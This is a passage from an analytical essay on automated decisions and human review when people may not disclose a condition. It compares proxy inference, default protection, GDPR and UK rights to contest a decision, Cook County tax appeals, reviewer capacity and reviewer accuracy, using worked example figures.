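Imana and colleagues correct for this by estimating how often the inference is wrong, using a dataset that records people's real group. Voter records in a few US states include race. No comparable records exist for people who have told nobody about a condition, so an operator would again need outside volunteers or a confidential survey.

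EU data protection law is a further obstacle. It allows health or ethnicity data to be used in a solely automated decision only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest, according to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026). A guess that someone is disabled looks a lot like health data. Everyone who isn't chosen for human review gets an automated decision that partly depends on that guess, which weakens any argument that the rule doesn't cover choosing cases for review. Asking for consent would be safer legally, though people who hide a condition may well refuse.

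Guessing whether someone has a condition would be hard to justify if an ordinary feature of the case points to the same problem. For example, a bank that reviews every application abandoned halfway learns that someone found the form difficult, and it doesn't need to record why.

### Protection as the default

The proxy in the last example sends people to a human if they look like members, while the opposite rule sends everyone unless they clearly look like non-members. ChatGPT's age prediction follows the second pattern. As OpenAI described it when the rollout began in January 2026, the system uses account details and patterns of use to estimate whether a user is under 18. If the estimate is uncertain or there is too little information, ChatGPT applies the restrictions meant for teenagers. An adult restricted by mistake can prove their age, for instance with a selfie.

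This design moves the burden of disclosure to people outside the protected group. A teenager gets the restrictions without saying anything, and an adult who objects has to identify themselves. This works because adults can prove their age with a selfie, whereas people have no comparable way to prove that they don't have an anxiety disorder.

The approach is also practical for OpenAI because the protected treatment is software, so a mistaken classification annoys some customers but takes no staff time, whereas human review does. Suppose the operator in the worked population confidently clears 70% of non-members and, wrongly, 10% of hidden members, and reviews all other silent cases. Errors in the affected group fall to 95, nearly as low as if everybody had disclosed. But this takes 3,640 reviews, more than twice as many as the first proxy, and total errors are slightly higher at 626.

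An operator could combine the two ideas by giving uncertain cases something cheaper than a full review. It could offer thousands of people extra time, simpler wording or a second automated attempt with different software by default, and reserve human assessors for the cases that still look doubtful.

### Rights to human review in Europe and Britain

Review on request doesn't require guessing anything about the people involved, and in Europe the law often requires it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions software alone makes that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing an online credit application. As Rijo explains, an organisation may make such a decision only if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention,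 give their view and contest the result.

Having a person sign off on a decision isn't enough to avoid these rules. European data protection authorities have said that human involvement must be more than "a token review". In the SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A second ruling, in February 2025, requires organisations to explain the procedure and principles they actually applied to the person affected.

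The authorities read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anybody complains. Under that reading, an organisation outside the three exceptions has to involve a human in every case, including those of hidden members. The European Commission has tried to change this. On 21 October 2026, EU governments agreed their position on a wider set of GDPR amendments (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and they now have to negotiate with the European Parliament. Article 22 remains in force as it is until those talks produce a new law.

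Britain, by contrast, has already loosened its rules. Since 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR have replaced Article 22. They allow most significant automated decisions as long as the organisation provides safeguards, with tighter limits where the decision uses health data or other sensitive categories. Erskine-Fox points out in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the change doesn't apply to earlier decisions.

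The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), draft guidance from what was then Britain's data protection regulator, spells out the duties. The organisation must explain the particular decision to the person, let them respond, let them obtain human intervention and let them contest the outcome. It should explain how to do this when it gives the decision. Reviewers need the authority to change the result, suitable training, and access to the facts the software used and anything the person adds. The organisation has one month to act on a request, or up to three if the request is complex. (A new body, the Information Commission, took over the regulator's work on 30 September 2026.)

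These safeguards don't require a person to declare a disability, which removes one reason for staying silent, but the person must still ask. The guidance is explicit that spot checks don't satisfy the duty, because the person doesn't initiate them. An operator that randomly reviews 600 cases has therefore not met its obligation to anyone. It still needs random reviews in addition to answering every request, because answering requests reveals nothing about people who never ask.

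The right also covers fewer decisions than it might seem to. According to the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), only 1% of UK businesses that handle digital personal data reported automated decision-making in 2024, compared with 10% of large ones. The ICO notes that many organisations describe their systems as "decision support", which falls outside the rules if a person is meaningfully involved. It also found some recruiters' privacy notices too vague or too hard to find, so some candidates may not have known they had the right to ask for a review.

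### Who asks for a review

Property tax appeals in Cook County show who uses such a right when nobody has to disclose anything. The county's software estimates each home's value, which determines the owner's property tax. An owner who thinks the estimate is too high can appeal to the assessor's office, and then to a separate Board of Review. Because the county had long over-assessed cheaper homes, their owners often had the best grounds for appeal.

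Liu analysed 3.7 million assessments from 2021 to 2024, of which owners appealed 13% to the assessor. The owner of a home assessed at 2.7 times the value of another was 6.5 percentage points more likely to appeal and, if they appealed, 23 points more likely to win a reduction. At the same assessed value, owners in a neighbourhood with only Black and Hispanic residents were about 5 points less likely to appeal than owners in one with none. They were also 12 points less likely to hire someone to represent them, although those who did appeal won somewhat more often. Liu can't observe which of the owners who didn't appeal were over-assessed, so these patterns don't show how many of them had a good case.

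Suppose something similar happens in the worked population, and that every wrong decision hurts the person who receives it. Among people who didn't disclose, 30% of non-members who receive a wrong decision ask for a review, but only 10% of hidden members who receive one do. In both groups, 5% of people who receive a right decision also ask. The operator gets about 600 requests on top of the 400 disclosed cases, and total errors fall to 575. By that measure, review on request is nearly as good as the best version of the three-answer form, with about half the reviews. It works well because people often know when a decision about them is wrong, which no routing rule could detect from their files.

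Yet 90 of the 107 errors it prevents are outside the affected group. Errors inside the group fall only from 232 to 215, but would fall to 178 if hidden members asked as readily as everyone else. An operator that watches its total error rate would see a large improvement and might not notice that the affected group had benefited little.

In Cook County, a better valuation model helped owners of cheap homes more than the right to appeal did. When the assessor replaced the old valuation method in Chicago in 2021, the extra burden on cheaper homes fell by about half. Liu found that this improvement was practically the same before and after appeals. The new model had lowered the relative valuations of homes whose owners would never have appealed.

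### When reviewers are scarce

The comparison so far has assumed that a reviewer is always available. Suppose instead that the operator can pay for 1,000 reviews, gives the first 400 to people who disclose, and assigns the remaining 600 at random among the cases the design selects.

| How the operator uses the other 600 reviews | Total errors | Errors in the affected group |
|---|---|---|
| People who chose "prefer not to say" (all hidden members decline) | 632 | 171 |
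| People the proxy flags | 651 | 189 |
| Anyone not clearly a non-member | 672 | 207 |
| People who ask for a review | 575 | 215 |
| Random silent cases | 689 | 223 |

The limit hurts protection by default the most, because that design spreads the same number of reviews over 3,240 people. Requests give the lowest total number of errors but almost the highest number in the group. An operator with few reviewers has to decide which of these figures matters more.

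People can still wait for decisions when review capacity is sufficient over the whole year. Over 250 working days, the three-answer form produces 7.6 reviews a day. If cases arrive at random and some take longer than others, a standard queueing formula gives the average time to a decision as one divided by the difference between daily capacity and daily arrivals. That is 2.5 working days with capacity for eight reviews a day, and less than half a day with capacity for ten. Protection by default would produce 14.6 reviews a day, more than either team could handle, so its backlog would grow all year.

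*To Defer or Not to Defer?* derives a routing rule that defers a case when the expected loss from the model's error exceeds the burden of the review plus the delay it causes to later cases. That delay increases as the queue grows, so the rule then defers only cases where the model is less accurate. In the paper's tests on medical questions, accounting for the queue made no difference when experts could keep up, but a large difference when they couldn't.

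This sensible rule disadvantages hidden members. A review prevents an average of 0.17 errors for someone who disclosed but only 0.08 for someone who declined to answer, because 60% of those who declined are non-members. As delays grow, an operator following the rule will stop reviewing people who declined well before it stops reviewing those who disclosed. In a busy month, the operator would return to reviewing only people who disclosed, even though nobody had decided to change the policy. Reserving a fixed number of reviews each day for people who decline would prevent this, but others would wait longer.

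### When reviewers are better or worse

All these results depend on a human who is wrong 8% of the time. If each design keeps sending the same cases to review, the totals change as follows:

| Design | Reviewers wrong 4% of the time | Wrong 8% | Wrong 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides everything | 750 | 750 | 750 |
| Review after disclosure only | 666 | 682 | 710 |
| Review everyone | 400 | 800 | 1,500 |
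| Disclosure, plus 600 random reviews | 649 | 689 | 759 |
| Three-answer form, hidden members decline | 481 | 557 | 690 |
| Disclosure, plus proxy inference | 551 | 618 | 734 |
| Disclosure, plus review unless clearly a non-member | 481 | 626 | 881 |
| Disclosure, plus review on request | 535 | 575 | 645 |

Reviewing everyone produces the fewest errors if human reviewers are wrong less than 5% of the time, because they are then more accurate than the model even on non-members. Between 5% and 10%, the three-answer form is best. Above 10%, review on request is best, because it uses fewer reviews and a larger share of them go to decisions that are wrong. Above about 25%, the model alone does at least as well.

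The designs rank differently within the affected group. If reviewers are wrong 15% of the time, the form leaves 150 errors in the group and review on request leaves 246. Reviewers may also be worse at the group's cases than at others, as clinicians reportedly are with darker skin. If they got 20% of the group's cases wrong and 8% of the rest, the form would result in 53 fewer errors than disclosure alone, instead of 125 fewer.

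Reviewers' accuracy depends partly on how they work. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) ran a randomised trial in one US county with child protection workers who decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random set of families, the workers could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the child's risk of removal to foster care. Children in those families later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group, with no rise in the overall number of investigations. The workers didn't simply follow the score, and notes from their discussions suggest that it drew their attention to other information, such as recent changes in a family.

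Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the score also did better than the score would have done alone. They had to estimate this because the law and practical constraints ruled out a trial in which the algorithm decided. The workers had information that the algorithm lacked, and they met in teams of about five. An operator that copied this might get its reviewers' error rate well below 8%, but reviewers who could handle 1,900 cases working separately would handle only 380 in teams of five, fewer than the 400 people who disclose.
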